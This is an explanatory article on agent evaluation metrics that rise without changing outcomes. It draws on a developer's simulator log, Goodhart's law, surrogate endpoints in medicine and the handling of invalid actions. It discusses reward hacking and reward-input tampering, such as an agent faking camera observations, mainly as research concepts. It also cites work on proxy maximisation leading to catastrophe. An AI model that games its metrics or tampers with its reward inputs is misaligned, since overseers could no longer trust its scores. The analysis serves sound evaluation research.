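# Agent evaluation metrics that improve without changing outcomes

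## What was the fix that would have changed only the score?

An AI agent is a language model that makes decisions or calls software tools over many steps, whereas a chatbot gives a single answer. The agent works in an environment, a program that holds the state of some world, such as an airline's database or a simulated city, and carries out or rejects the agent's requests. In games and simulators, developers usually call this program the engine. Developers use metrics to tell whether a change improved the agent. Some metrics record the outcome people care about, such as lives saved, money spent or a task done correctly. Others are proxy metrics, which developers use in place of the outcome because they are cheaper or faster to measure, or less noisy.

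Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with an agent that books flights. The agent may end by telling the customer that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Anthropic calls the complete record of what the agent wrote and did the transcript, and the final state of the environment the outcome. A grader, which is any logic that scores some part of the agent's performance, can score either the transcript or the outcome.

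Grading the transcript makes sense as long as better behaviour in the transcript goes with better results in the world. But a developer can make an outcome-neutral change, which improves a metric on every test run without changing the outcomes. In June 2026 the developer Kenny Ademolu came within one edit of making such a change to Aftershock, a disaster-response simulator, but noticed in time and published an account of it.

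### The simulator

Ademolu built the simulator Aftershock for Qwen Cloud's *Global AI Hackathon Series*, in which teams of one to five people made agents with Alibaba's Qwen language models. The *Aftershock build log* covers the project from design to tuning, and its first post, *When does a society of small Qwen models beat one big model?* (2026), explains how the simulator works. An earthquake hits a city, and missions with deadlines appear on a map, such as a collapsed school with people inside or a hospital with a few hours of generator fuel left. Six agents divide the work and share a fixed pool of ambulances, rescue crews, fire engines and fuel. The small, cheap model qwen3.5-flash plays the medical, fire and rescue, logistics, infrastructure and public communications officers, and the somewhat more capable qwen3.5-plus plays the incident commander.

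Time in the simulator moves in ticks. The agents read a short description of the situation and return their decisions in a fixed format, and the engine checks each decision before applying it. If a decision is invalid, the engine rejects it and the agent reads the reason on its next turn. If valid requests conflict, an auction decides who gets what. *We drew the agent auction on the map* (Ademolu, 2026) describes three incidents that need ambulances in the same tick when the pool can cover only two. The incidents in the Harbor and Hospital districts get ambulances, and the one in the Market district gets a ruling that the pool is empty. A full run takes roughly 240 model calls.

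The simulator scores each run on lives saved, response time, missions failed and cost in model fees. Ademolu calls the six agents and their auction a "society" and compares it with three alternatives on the same disasters. The society saved an average of 103.2 lives a run and failed 0.4 missions, for $0.042. One large model doing every job, qwen3-max, saved 104.2 lives for $0.065. Five small models without the auction saved 75.6 lives and failed 3.0 missions. Hand-written scripts that used the auction but no language model saved 106.8 lives with no model fees.

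Plain scripts had done as well as any of the language models, so Ademolu concluded that tuning the models was unlikely to save many more lives. She decided that the society could honestly offer only low cost and discipline, meaning that its agents follow their instructions.

### Comparing two versions on the same disasters

Every disaster in Aftershock comes from a seed, a number that fixes all of the engine's random choices. The same seed with the same decisions gives the same run, byte for byte, but the agents' decisions can vary between runs. *Build the ruler first. It killed our biggest feature* (Ademolu, 2026) describes running one world twice with a fixed sampling seed sent in each request to the models; the two runs diverged on the first tick.

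The number of lives saved varies with the disaster and with the model's own randomness. Ademolu ran each seed three times and attributed 79% of the variance to the disaster and 21% to the model. Ademolu's *We added native function calling* (2026) reports that the same version of the society saved 140, 86, 81, 98 and 111 lives on the five standard seeds. A new version tested on the first seed would therefore look much better than an old version tested on the third, regardless of what had changed.

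The remedy is paired runs, in which the developer runs both versions on the same starting worlds and subtracts one result from the other for each world, so both versions face the same easy and hard disasters. Ademolu then applied a sign test, based on the number of worlds in which the new version did better, and computed a confidence interval for the average difference.

Reports of such comparisons use p-values and 95% confidence intervals. A p-value is the probability of a test result at least as extreme as the observed one if the two versions did not really differ and the test's other assumptions held. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method whose ranges would contain the true value 95% of the time over many valid uses. People misread both. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed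 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found mistakes in every group, including statisticians. A common mistake is to read the p-value as the probability that a hypothesis is true.

### The agent that kept breaking its rules

*The fix that would have only fooled the scoreboard* (Ademolu, 2026) describes what happened when the tuning began. Each agent has a written playbook, its "doctrine", and ordinary code checks the decisions recorded in a run against it. The conformance rate is the share of decisions that obey the rules, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. It is attractive to tune because the checker always gives the same record the same score, and the score varies far less from run to run than the number of lives does.

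The playbook raised the team's conformance rate from 0.696 to 0.852. The rate rose in all five worlds, with no sign that the playbook reduced the number of lives saved (100.4 without it, 104.2 with it). The infrastructure agent, whose decisions include sending repair crews to blocked roads, lagged behind the other roles. It stayed below 0.70 even with its playbook, and three habits in the record explained the low score.

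Every request carries an urgency number, and the infrastructure agent set it to 9 every time, even for minor incidents with distant deadlines. It also resubmitted decisions that the engine had just rejected, and it ordered road repairs in districts where no road was blocked or when no repair crew was free.

Ademolu's first remedy was to rewrite the agent's prompt, the instructions that the model reads on every turn. The new version tied each rule to the exact fields that the agent already saw in its description of the situation. This raised conformance with the urgency rule from 0.35 to 1.00 but barely helped with the repair rule. The repair instruction was very plain (repair a district only if it appears on the list of blocked ones and at least one crew is available), but the small model kept ordering repairs that could not happen.

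Ademolu's explanation is that under the urgency rule the model only has to put a number on a scale, guided by a threshold in the prompt, while under the repair rule it has to check two facts and then hold back from an action it would otherwise take. That seems plausible, though it rests on one rewrite of one prompt for one small model. The log has no separate figure for the resubmitted decisions.

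### The guard

Code can check the conditions when the model doesn't. Ademolu's backlog already included the idea of a guard, which is code between the agent and the engine that inspects each decision and stops the bad ones. Here it would have compared each road repair with the list of blocked districts and the number of free crews, and stopped the repair if either condition failed. A guard is a natural thing to build because a few lines of code can always enforce a rule that a prompt enforces only half the time.

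While tracing the program to find the right place for the guard, Ademolu saw what it would do.

In a tick without the guard, the infrastructure agent might order a repair in a district where the roads are open. The engine validates the order, finds nothing to repair and declines it before it consumes anything, so no crew leaves the pool and the city doesn't change. But the conformance checker counts every decision the agent issues, whether or not the engine carries it out, so it marks the impossible repair as a breach.

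With the guard added, the agent reads the same description and the unchanged model orders the same repair, but the guard blocks the order before it reaches the engine. No crew leaves the pool, and the city again stays as it was. The model fees are also the same, because the model has already written out its decision by the time the guard checks it. The only difference is that the record no longer contains the attempt, so the checker has no breach to mark.

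The effect on the score is simple arithmetic. Let an agent issue *n* decisions in a run, of which *v* break a rule, and let *b* of those *v* be orders that the engine would have refused anyway. Without the guard the conformance rate is

(*n* − *v*) / *n*

and with the guard, which removes those *b* attempts from the record, it is

(*n* − *v*) / (*n* − *b*).

The guard shrinks the denominator but leaves the numerator unchanged, because the agent makes as many good decisions as before. For example, a hypothetical agent that issues 50 decisions, 10 of them impossible repairs and the rest correct, scores 40/50, or 0.80, without the guard. With the guard, it scores 40/40, or 1.00, although the same 40 decisions reach the city in both cases.

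Such a gain would have looked excellent in a test, because it would have appeared in every world where the agent ordered at least one impossible repair, too consistently to be luck. Ademolu calls building the guard "reward-hacking my own benchmark". Reward hacking normally means that an AI system gets a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Here the developer would have done it for the system, and in good faith, since the plan began as an attempt to make an agent follow its rules.

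Ademolu never built the guard, so the conclusion that the world would have played out identically comes from reading the code and has not been tested with a paired run. The reasoning is strong on the main point, because an order the engine refuses consumes nothing, just like an order it never receives. The reasoning is weaker on a side effect. The engine sends the agent a reason with each refusal, and a guard that silently dropped orders would also have removed that message, which might have changed what the agent did next.

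This evidence comes from one developer's log, written for a hackathon that also gave prizes for blog posts. The case is still instructive because little of it depends on trusting the measurements. The engine's refusal, the checker's way of counting and the guard's position between them are enough to show that adding the guard would raise the score, and that the refused repairs would cost the city nothing with or without it. In a commercial agent, different teams may well maintain these three pieces in separate programs, and the person who adds the guard may never read the code that refuses the order. Ademolu was already a careful tester, with paired worlds and a sign test available, but the problem was exposed by looking at where the refused orders went.

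### What a stronger model did to the same score

After ruling out the guard, Ademolu asked whether anything could change the behaviour, and whether changing it would matter. To test this, Ademolu gave only the infrastructure role the more capable model, qwen3.5-plus, changed nothing else, and ran both versions on the same five seeds.

| Measure | Small model (flash) | Stronger model (plus) | Change |
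|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance on the repair rule | 0.560 | 0.957 | +0.40 |
| Conformance of the role as a whole | 0.863 | 0.986 | +0.123, higher in all five worlds |
| Lives saved per run | 103.6 | 103.8 | +0.2 |
| Cost per run | $0.041 | $0.054 | +33% |

The small model's 0.863 seems inconsistent with the earlier statement that this role stayed below 0.70, and Ademolu does not explain the difference. The rewritten prompt is the probable cause, because it came between the two measurements and a rule's score rising from 0.35 to 1.00 should also raise the role's total.

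The stronger model nearly stopped ordering impossible repairs when given the same instructions that the small model had not followed. Ademolu attributes the failure to the small model's ability rather than the prompt, and calls this limit a "capability floor". The test shows that the prompt was clear enough for a better model to follow, but it doesn't rule out a different prompt working on the small one.

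The guard would have raised the score by changing the record of the agent's behaviour but not the behaviour itself. With the stronger model, the behaviour changed and was recorded correctly, so a reader would have been right to take 0.986 to mean "this agent now follows its rules". Yet the average outcome in lives did not change. If impossible repairs had been doing harm indirectly, for instance by taking the place of useful orders, removing almost all of them should have improved that average.

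Ademolu reports a p-value of 1.0 for the difference in lives, which in a sign test means that the worlds split about as evenly as they could between better and worse. This does not prove that there was no effect. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that even when p equals 1, many other effect sizes remain highly consistent with the data. Five worlds are too few to exclude a modest gain or loss. The better reason to believe that impossible repairs caused no loss of life is that the engine's code refuses them before they use anything up. The test result is consistent with this, though a test this small can give only limited support.

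### Why it became an option

Ademolu kept the small model as the default for the infrastructure role and made the stronger model optional because of its price. The society's main appeal was that it saved as many lives as one large model for about 35% less money. The large model working alone costs only $0.065 a run, so paying an extra 1.3 cents for the upgrade would use up roughly half of that saving. In return, the user would get near-perfect obedience to a rule whose breaches the engine already made harmless. Ademolu had also made an earlier feature optional, a different format for the agents' decisions, because it doubled the cost without saving more lives.

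According to Ademolu, the setting is for cases where discipline matters more than dollars. For example, someone might want to connect these agents to another engine that carries out every well-formed order it receives. An order for an impossible repair would then send a real crew to an open road.

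## What does it mean for a metric to be decoupled from an outcome?

The same agent, rule and checker could work with Aftershock's engine, where impossible repairs are harmless, or with one that acts on every order, where they waste crews. To find out whether the conformance rate affects lives saved, one therefore has to trace what happens to a decision after the agent issues it, because the rate alone can't show this.

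### Two paths from one decision

An attempt is a decision that the agent issues, whether or not the environment carries it out. Every attempt in Aftershock has consequences along two paths:

- the log path: attempt → log → checker → conformance rate
- the world path: attempt → engine → city → lives saved

A change to the system is outcome-neutral when it makes a difference only along the log path, wherever the new code sits. The guard that Ademolu nearly built would have sat on the world path, between the agent and the engine. It would still have been outcome-neutral, because it would have stopped only orders that the engine refuses anyway, so nothing downstream of the engine would have changed.

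Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, formalize such paths as causal influence diagrams, in which a solid arrow means that one quantity may causally affect another. They warn that if no chain of arrows leads from X to Y, X cannot affect Y, but if a chain exists, X may or may not affect Y. This is because the mechanism at the end of an arrow can ignore its input, as Aftershock's engine ignores impossible repairs. A correct diagram of the simulator would still have an arrow from attempts to the city, because valid repairs reopen roads. The diagram alone therefore could not show that the guard was pointless, which follows from a validation rule inside the engine.

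Suppose an agent issues 100 decisions in a run. Eighty obey the rules, and the engine carries them out. The other 20 are impossible repairs, which the engine refuses. The conformance rate is 0.80, and a developer could raise it to 1.00 in several ways.

| Version | Attempts in the log | Attempts that obey the rules | Conformance rate | Orders the engine carries out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged agent | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 80 |
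| Guard drops the 20 impossible repairs | 80 | 80 | 1.00 | 80 |
| Better model orders 20 valid repairs instead | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Better model orders nothing instead | 80 | 80 | 1.00 | 80 |

The guard and the model that finds 20 valid repairs both score 1.00, but only that model changes what the environment carries out. In the last row, a model that has learned to hold back leaves the same log as the guard, with 80 good decisions and nothing else. Neither of them saves anybody in Aftershock. If a developer moved both agents to an engine that obeys every order, and left the guard behind, the unchanged agent would send out crews for nothing 20 times, while the model that learned to hold back would not.

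Twenty extra repairs don't necessarily save lives, because reopening a road saves someone only if an ambulance needed that road to reach them in time. As Ademolu's test of the stronger model suggests, a change can affect earlier steps on the world path without affecting the outcome.

Let Δ*M* be the average effect of a change on the metric, and Δ*Y* its average effect on the outcome, across the same starting worlds. The change is outcome-neutral if Δ*M* > 0 and Δ*Y* = 0. Neutrality is a property of the change, not of the metric alone, and it depends on which outcome is measured. That switch of models was neutral for lives, as far as so small a test can show, but not for cost. The claim "this metric is decoupled" is therefore incomplete unless it names the change, the outcome and the environment.

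### Goodhart's law

Trouble with proxies is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. His original version, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), was that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to a reformulation by Keith Hoskin that Marilyn Strathern made popular.

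Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. They say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimising a proxy for a goal makes the statistical relationship between the two collapse.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the metric equals the goal plus random error, then choosing the highest scorer partly selects for luck, and the winner will usually be worse than its score suggests. A developer who tries forty prompts and keeps the top scorer has this problem. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable with any inexact metric.

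Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes a system into conditions where the old relationship between metric and outcome no longer holds. For example, if a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits, its readings stop predicting damage in the usual way.

In causal Goodhart, the regulator's intervention changes the relationship between the metric and the outcome. Someone may use a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, but enough windmills in one place will slow the wind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a version for language models. Suppose informative answers tend to be both long and good. A model that scores answers may then learn to favour length, and anyone who selects answers by its score will get longer ones that are no better.

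Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with different goals. For example, in a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a post about an earlier version of this list, objects that the regressional kind shouldn't be called a Goodhart effect. Height predicts basketball ability imperfectly, so the tallest person won't be the best player, but selecting people by height doesn't make it a worse predictor. The post also argues that the adversarial category is too broad. Manheim replied that the joint paper had tied the regressional kind more clearly to its statistical basis, and agreed that the adversarial kind needed more work.

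Regardless of that dispute, three of the four kinds clearly don't describe the guard. Luck plays no part in its gain. The city stays as it was, so it faces no unfamiliar conditions. And no agent is exploiting its grader, because the model still issues the same orders.

The remaining type is causal Goodhart. It includes a case that Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, where the regulator sets the metric and affects nothing else. Their example is a teacher who changes students' grades. The students haven't learned anything more, and their grades are no longer evidence of how much they have learned.

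Another possible description within the causal category is what Manheim and Garrabrant call an intermediary intervention. The regulator alters something on the causal chain from the goal to the metric, which breaks the connection and can raise the metric without affecting the goal. If the goal is an obedient agent, the log is an intermediary, because obedience shows up in the log and the log determines the score. The description doesn't fit when the goal is lives saved, because saving lives doesn't cause log entries; the agent's attempts cause both the entries and the lives saved. Metric manipulation is then the better fit, provided the log counts as part of the measuring apparatus.

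Whether the metric collapsed also depends on the goal. If the goal is obedience, it collapsed fully, because the conformance rate tracked obedience before the guard, but afterward the score on the repair rule would be perfect whether or not the agent ordered impossible repairs. With lives as the goal, there was no relationship to lose, since this part of the score had no connection to lives from the first run. Goodhart's law describes good measures that go bad under pressure, so it doesn't help much with a measure that was never connected to the outcome.

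### Tampering with the record

Everitt and colleagues have more exact terms for what the guard would have done. They study agents that act to maximise a numerical reward, which a program called the reward function computes from its input. An agent can tamper with either the reward function itself, for instance by rewriting its code, or the function's input.

One hypothetical example of input tampering is a self-driving car that discovers a GPS bug that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. Another is an agent in a small grid world that earns reward for each diamond its camera shows in a goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to the camera image.

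The guard is a case of input tampering, like the pictures on the lens. It doesn't change the checker's code, and the checker would still have applied the right rules correctly, but to a log missing 20 attempts. Everitt and colleagues count something as input tampering when the agent pushes the relationship between the facts and the observation outside its intended range. In Aftershock, the log is intended to hold every decision the agent makes, and the conformance rate measures conformance only while it does. If the guard blocked the same orders but logged each one as an attempt, the log would still be complete and the rate in the example would stay at 0.80.

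The analogy is imperfect because in their paper the agent does the tampering, and does it to increase its reward. They define an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. Ademolu's agent received no reward from the checker, and the developer would have done the tampering unintentionally. The same question of who is acting arises in Manheim and Garrabrant's teacher example. They classify changing the grades as metric manipulation only if the teacher is the regulator. If the teacher is an agent working to somebody else's metric, they classify the same act differently.

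Even so, tampering with the measurement's input seems the better description of the guard, as long as "tampering" implies nothing about motive. "Goodhart's law" suggests a measure that becomes less reliable as people rely on it, whereas here a single edit would have been enough to make it unreliable. The tampering description also directs a developer to the right place, between the agent and the checker. Everitt and colleagues analyse one remedy, a reward based on the agent's entire history of actions and observations. The equivalent here would be a checker that reads the model's own output before it reaches any guard.

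### What medicine asks of a proxy

In the other half of Ademolu's result, a stronger model raised the score without tampering, but the number of lives saved did not change. Medicine has better tools for explaining this, because medical researchers have spent decades studying when a quick measurement can replace the outcome patients care about. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) argues that scores for how an AI agent works are proxies in exactly the medical sense.

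A trial that counts deaths often has to follow many patients for a long time. Researchers therefore like to use surrogate endpoints, such as tumour shrinkage, cholesterol or blood pressure, which respond sooner. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set a strict standard for them. A variable is a surrogate for the true endpoint only if a test of whether the treatment affects the variable is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint. Prentice turned this into a condition that researchers can check against data:

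*λ*(*t*; *S*, *x*) = *λ*(*t*; *S*)

Here *λ* is the rate at which patients die, or suffer whatever event the trial counts, at time *t*. *S* is the surrogate's history up to that time, and *x* is the treatment. The equation means that once a doctor knows the surrogate's history, knowing the treatment doesn't improve the forecast. Prentice also required the surrogate to carry some information about this rate, and ruled out cases where a treatment changes the surrogate in ways that cancel out exactly in the average risk.

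This condition is much stricter than correlation. Patients whose tumours disappear may well live longer than other patients, yet tumour disappearance can still fail the condition because a toxic treatment can kill in ways that don't involve the tumour. Two treatments with the same effect on tumours will then have different death rates. Breast cancer screening shows how hard the condition is to satisfy. To use a diagnosis of advanced cancer as a surrogate for death, researchers must define "advanced" broadly enough that the cancers left out carry almost no risk of death, but narrowly enough that women who receive the diagnosis face the same risk whether or not they had been screened. Prentice notes that these two requirements compete.

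The conformance rate fails the condition in the example of the 100 decisions. The version with the guard and the version with 20 valid repairs both score 1.00, but the engine carries out 80 orders in the first and 100 in the second. If the repairs save anyone, knowing which change the developer made improves a forecast of the outcome even when the score is already known.

Under Prentice's 1989 definition, whether a measure is a surrogate depends on the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may be a surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs against high blood pressure, but is unlikely to be one when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Prentice also quotes Wittes, Lakatos and Probstfield on the possibility that a new intervention lowers a risk factor "by some pathway irrelevant to the development of morbid events". Such a change is outcome-neutral, and medical statisticians had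 described it decades before anyone wrote a guard for a language model.

Later authors think Prentice asked too much. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the standard very high and probably unrealistic. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for reporting trials, considers the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, propose a looser requirement, that a treatment's effect on the surrogate should reliably predict its effect on the clinical outcome.

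*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies a requirement of this kind to products built on language models. It treats each change to the product as a clinical trial, with one effect on the automated tests, or evals, and another on users. The evals are a good basis for releasing changes only if, over a class of similar changes, the effect on the evals predicts the effect on users. Schultzberg calls this trial-level surrogacy and proves that neither it nor Prentice's condition implies the other.

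A metric can meet Prentice's condition and still fail to predict which changes will help users. Suppose each change affects users only through answer length, which the evals reward, as the condition requires. If longer answers please users after some changes and annoy them after others, a higher eval score doesn't help predict whether the next change will help. It is also possible that every change raises the eval score and user satisfaction by equal amounts through separate routes. The score would then predict perfectly which changes to release, even though it would fail Prentice's condition every time.

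Schultzberg concludes that the risk of releasing a harmful change because of a good eval result depends on the outcome and the class of changes, as well as on the eval itself. In Aftershock, a higher conformance score predicts little if the class includes guards along with new prompts and new models. If the class contains only changes that leave the log complete, the score at least tracks behaviour, though behaviour may still have no effect on lives.

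### A proxy that improved while patients died

A neutral change wastes effort and misleads people about the system, but it doesn't affect the outcome. Improving some proxies makes the outcome worse. The best-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s.

Some people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These beats are a risk factor for sudden death, and several drugs suppress them. Suppressing them therefore looked like a way to save lives, but the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) notes that nobody knew whether it did.

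By the end of March 1989 the investigators had recruited 2,309 patients who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour and few or no symptoms. They first tried the drugs on everyone and recorded each patient's heart rhythm. One of three drugs initially suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 patients (75%). They then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo, so a drug had already improved the proxy in every patient they compared.

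Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, were killing people, so the investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch gives the death counts from the final analysis, which includes slightly more patients. Both reports cover about ten months on average.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths, preliminary report | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests, preliminary report | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
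| All deaths, final analysis | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

In the preliminary report, patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as patients on the placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. This is much stronger evidence than anything from Aftershock, because the trial assigned patients at random, the groups were large, and even the low end of the interval would be a serious harm. The extra beats did identify patients at higher risk, and the drugs did suppress them, but it was wrong to infer that suppressing the beats would remove the risk.

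*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses these drugs to illustrate the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome worse. Suppose that damaged heart muscle causes both the extra beats and the sudden deaths. A drug that only suppressed the beats would not change the death rate, making it the medical equivalent of Ademolu's guard. If the drug also harms the heart in another way, patients have fewer extra beats but more of them die.

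Prentice's condition forbids routes that bypass the surrogate, but *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) points out that the paradox remains possible without a further guarantee of monotonicity, which roughly means that more of the surrogate is never worse. Suppose a substance in the blood protects people up to some level and poisons them above it. Most people are below that level, so in the general population more of the substance goes with longer life. A drug that acts only through this substance could raise its average level and still kill patients by taking them past the safe point.

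### Neutral and harmful decoupling

When a change raises the metric, the decoupling is neutral if the outcome stays the same (Δ*Y* = 0) and harmful if the outcome gets worse. People often group both under Goodhart's law, but mathematical work on the law distinguishes them.

Most of this work starts from a simple model, *M* = *G* + *ξ*, in which the metric *M* is the goal *G* plus a discrepancy *ξ*. To represent optimisation, the theorist keeps only the cases where *M* exceeds some threshold *m*, raises the threshold, and watches what happens to *G*. Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish four results:

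- No Goodhart effect: the metric stays informative among the high scorers, and the goal rises to its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation between metric and goal fades to zero among the high scorers, but the goal still rises to its maximum.
- Weak: the expected value of the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- Strong: the goal falls to its minimum.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes optimisation as useless in the weak case and harmful in the strong one.

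Which of these occurs depends a good deal on how common extreme values are. If *G* and *ξ* are independent and normally distributed with variances of 4 and 1, Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula gives an expected goal of about 0.8*m* when *m* is large. A fifth of the apparent gain is error, but the goal keeps rising, so the effect is benign. The effect is harmful when large errors are much more common than large values of the goal, because a very high score then probably results from a very large error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

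That paper assumed that the error was independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped this assumption and constructed an example in which large errors tend to occur with low values of the goal. In their example, selecting hard on the metric drives the goal towards zero, and does so faster when extreme errors are rarer, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the independent case.

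Whether a metric is decoupled from an outcome also depends on how strongly the metric is optimised. In the model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy brings about a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. An agent with sufficiently limited capabilities and a suitable proxy improves on the present state of affairs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a positive correlation between a proxy and its target doesn't establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the target, but cautions against concluding that every proxy becomes harmful or that more optimisation always makes things worse.

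The guard fits none of these regimes well. The models of Majka and El-Mhamdi describe selection from a fixed population of cases, whereas the guard changes how the score is produced. In their notation, it would add to *ξ* and leave *G* unchanged, however common extreme errors were and at ordinary scores as easily as at very high ones. Optimizing the score harder would not make things worse either. In the example, once the guard has dropped the 20 impossible repairs, the score is 1.00 and no failures remain to drop.

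But a small mistake in the guard could turn it from neutral to harmful. Suppose it uses an outdated list of blocked roads and drops 10 valid repairs along with the 20 impossible ones. The log then holds 70 attempts that all obey the rules, so the conformance rate is again 1.00. But the engine carries out 70 orders instead of 80, and 10 roads that crews would have reopened stay blocked.

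## What does the environment do with a bad decision?

Aftershock's engine rejects an impossible repair before it uses anything up. Other environments handle bad decisions differently, so the same rate of invalid decisions can be harmless in one program and ruinous in another. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a work on the theory of learning agents, gives the example of a chess player moving their feet during a game. This "invalid" action has no effect on the game unless the player accidentally knocks over the board. A designer can also attach a large penalty to invalid actions.

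Published environments for language-model agents follow at least five rules for handling invalid decisions. To compare them, suppose an agent plays a nine-turn game and each decision independently has a 10% chance of being invalid.

| What the environment does with an invalid decision | What this costs the agent |
|---|---|
| Refuses it and lets the agent try again | Nothing in the game |
| Refuses it but counts the turn as used | 0.9 turns a game on average |
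| Carries out a default action instead | Its choice of action on 0.9 turns a game |
| Ends the game as a loss | A 61% chance of losing this way, or 9% with one retry per turn |
| Carries it out | Whatever harm the action does |

The 61% is the chance of at least one error in nine turns (1 − 0.9⁹). With a retry, the agent loses only if it errs twice in the same turn, so its chance of losing is about 9% (1 − (1 − 0.1²)⁹). The invalid-action rate is 10% in every row.

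### Refusals that leave the turn intact

*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) tested 12 language models on Chinese chess. Each game started from one of 119 endgame positions in which Red can force checkmate. The model played Red by typing commands, and a strong chess program defended. The environment rejected illegal moves and let the model try again, but repeated illegal moves in one turn forfeited the game.

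The models played under two conditions. In one, they received the board state and a list of legal moves after every move. In the other, they received the board state once and then had to track it from the reported moves.

In this environment, the effect of an illegal move depends on whether the model recovers from it. Without the board, rejected commands made up 5% to 9% of the actions of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but these models forfeited only 0.3% to 1.1% of their games because they usually recovered. Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 recovered from fewer than 5% of their rejected commands, and each forfeited 93.8% of its games.

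### Refusals that use up a turn

*MindTopo* (Ge, Liu et al., 2026) tests models on spatial puzzles, five of which take many moves. In one called Untangle, the model moves the ends of ropes around a pegboard until no two ropes cross. The model has 15 actions, and an illegal move uses one up without changing the board.

How much this matters depends on how many spare actions the model has. On the easy level of Swap, where the model rearranges lettered blocks, the budget is 1.2 times the shortest solution, rounded up. If the shortest solution takes 10 moves, the model gets 12 actions. It can make at most two illegal moves and still succeed, and only if its other moves follow a shortest solution.

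The action budget is much looser on the hard level of Chat Noir, where the model has to trap a moving cat by blocking cells. The model gets 47 to 50 actions, and a search program found winning sequences of 6 to 24 actions. A model could waste more than 20 actions and still have enough left to win, provided the cat doesn't move in the meantime.

A low rate of illegal moves doesn't guarantee success either. As a baseline, Ge and colleagues ran a policy that picks at random among the legal actions. It never makes an illegal move, but it solves only 0.53% of the puzzles. They also examined 175 failed attempts by each of two models and assigned each failure one main cause. Gemini-3.1-Pro solved 4.2% of the puzzles. Violations of the puzzle's dynamics were the main cause of 0.6% of its failures, while poor planning was the main cause of 41.1%. InternVL3.5-241B solved none, and such violations were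 the main cause of 29.1% of its failures. Fixing them might help InternVL a little, but Gemini still fails most puzzles even though violations are rarely the main cause.

*RewardFlow* (2026) reproduces part of a run in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, in which the agent has to put a cool apple in the microwave. The agent goes to a cabinet and then repeats the command to go there. The game replies "Nothing happens", and the agent opens the cabinet one step later than it could have. As in Swap, whether the lost step matters depends on how many steps are left.

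### A default action in place of the agent's own

An environment can also replace an invalid decision with one of its own. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference that had four games and 944 agents from 76 teams. One game was a three-player prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chose every round whether to cooperate with or defect against each opponent. If an agent's answer didn't fit the required format, the program entered "cooperate".

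Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Suppose an agent means to defect but garbles its answer, and the answer counts as cooperation. If the opponent cooperates, the agent gets 3 points instead of 5, and the opponent gets 3 instead of 0. If the opponent defects, the agent gets 0 instead of 1, and the opponent gets 5 instead of 1. The player with the highest total wins, so a formatting mistake can decide the winner.

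The competition nevertheless recorded an error rate of 0% over 7,556 games of this kind. The organisers acknowledge that this is partly because invalid actions were replaced automatically. They kept the original text of every invalid action in the game logs, so other researchers could count the mistakes that the official rate leaves out.

This is the reverse of the problem with Ademolu's guard, which would have improved the score without changing the outcomes. Fixing an agent's formatting here might help it win more games, but the error rate would stay at zero.

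### Loss of the game

The other games in the competition were harsher. In Colonel Blotto, two players divide troops among three battlefields, and two invalid answers in a row lose the game. One small model from the team Odyssean forfeited 77 of its 79 games this way and won only one. Code that corrected its invalid answers would therefore have had a real chance of improving its results.

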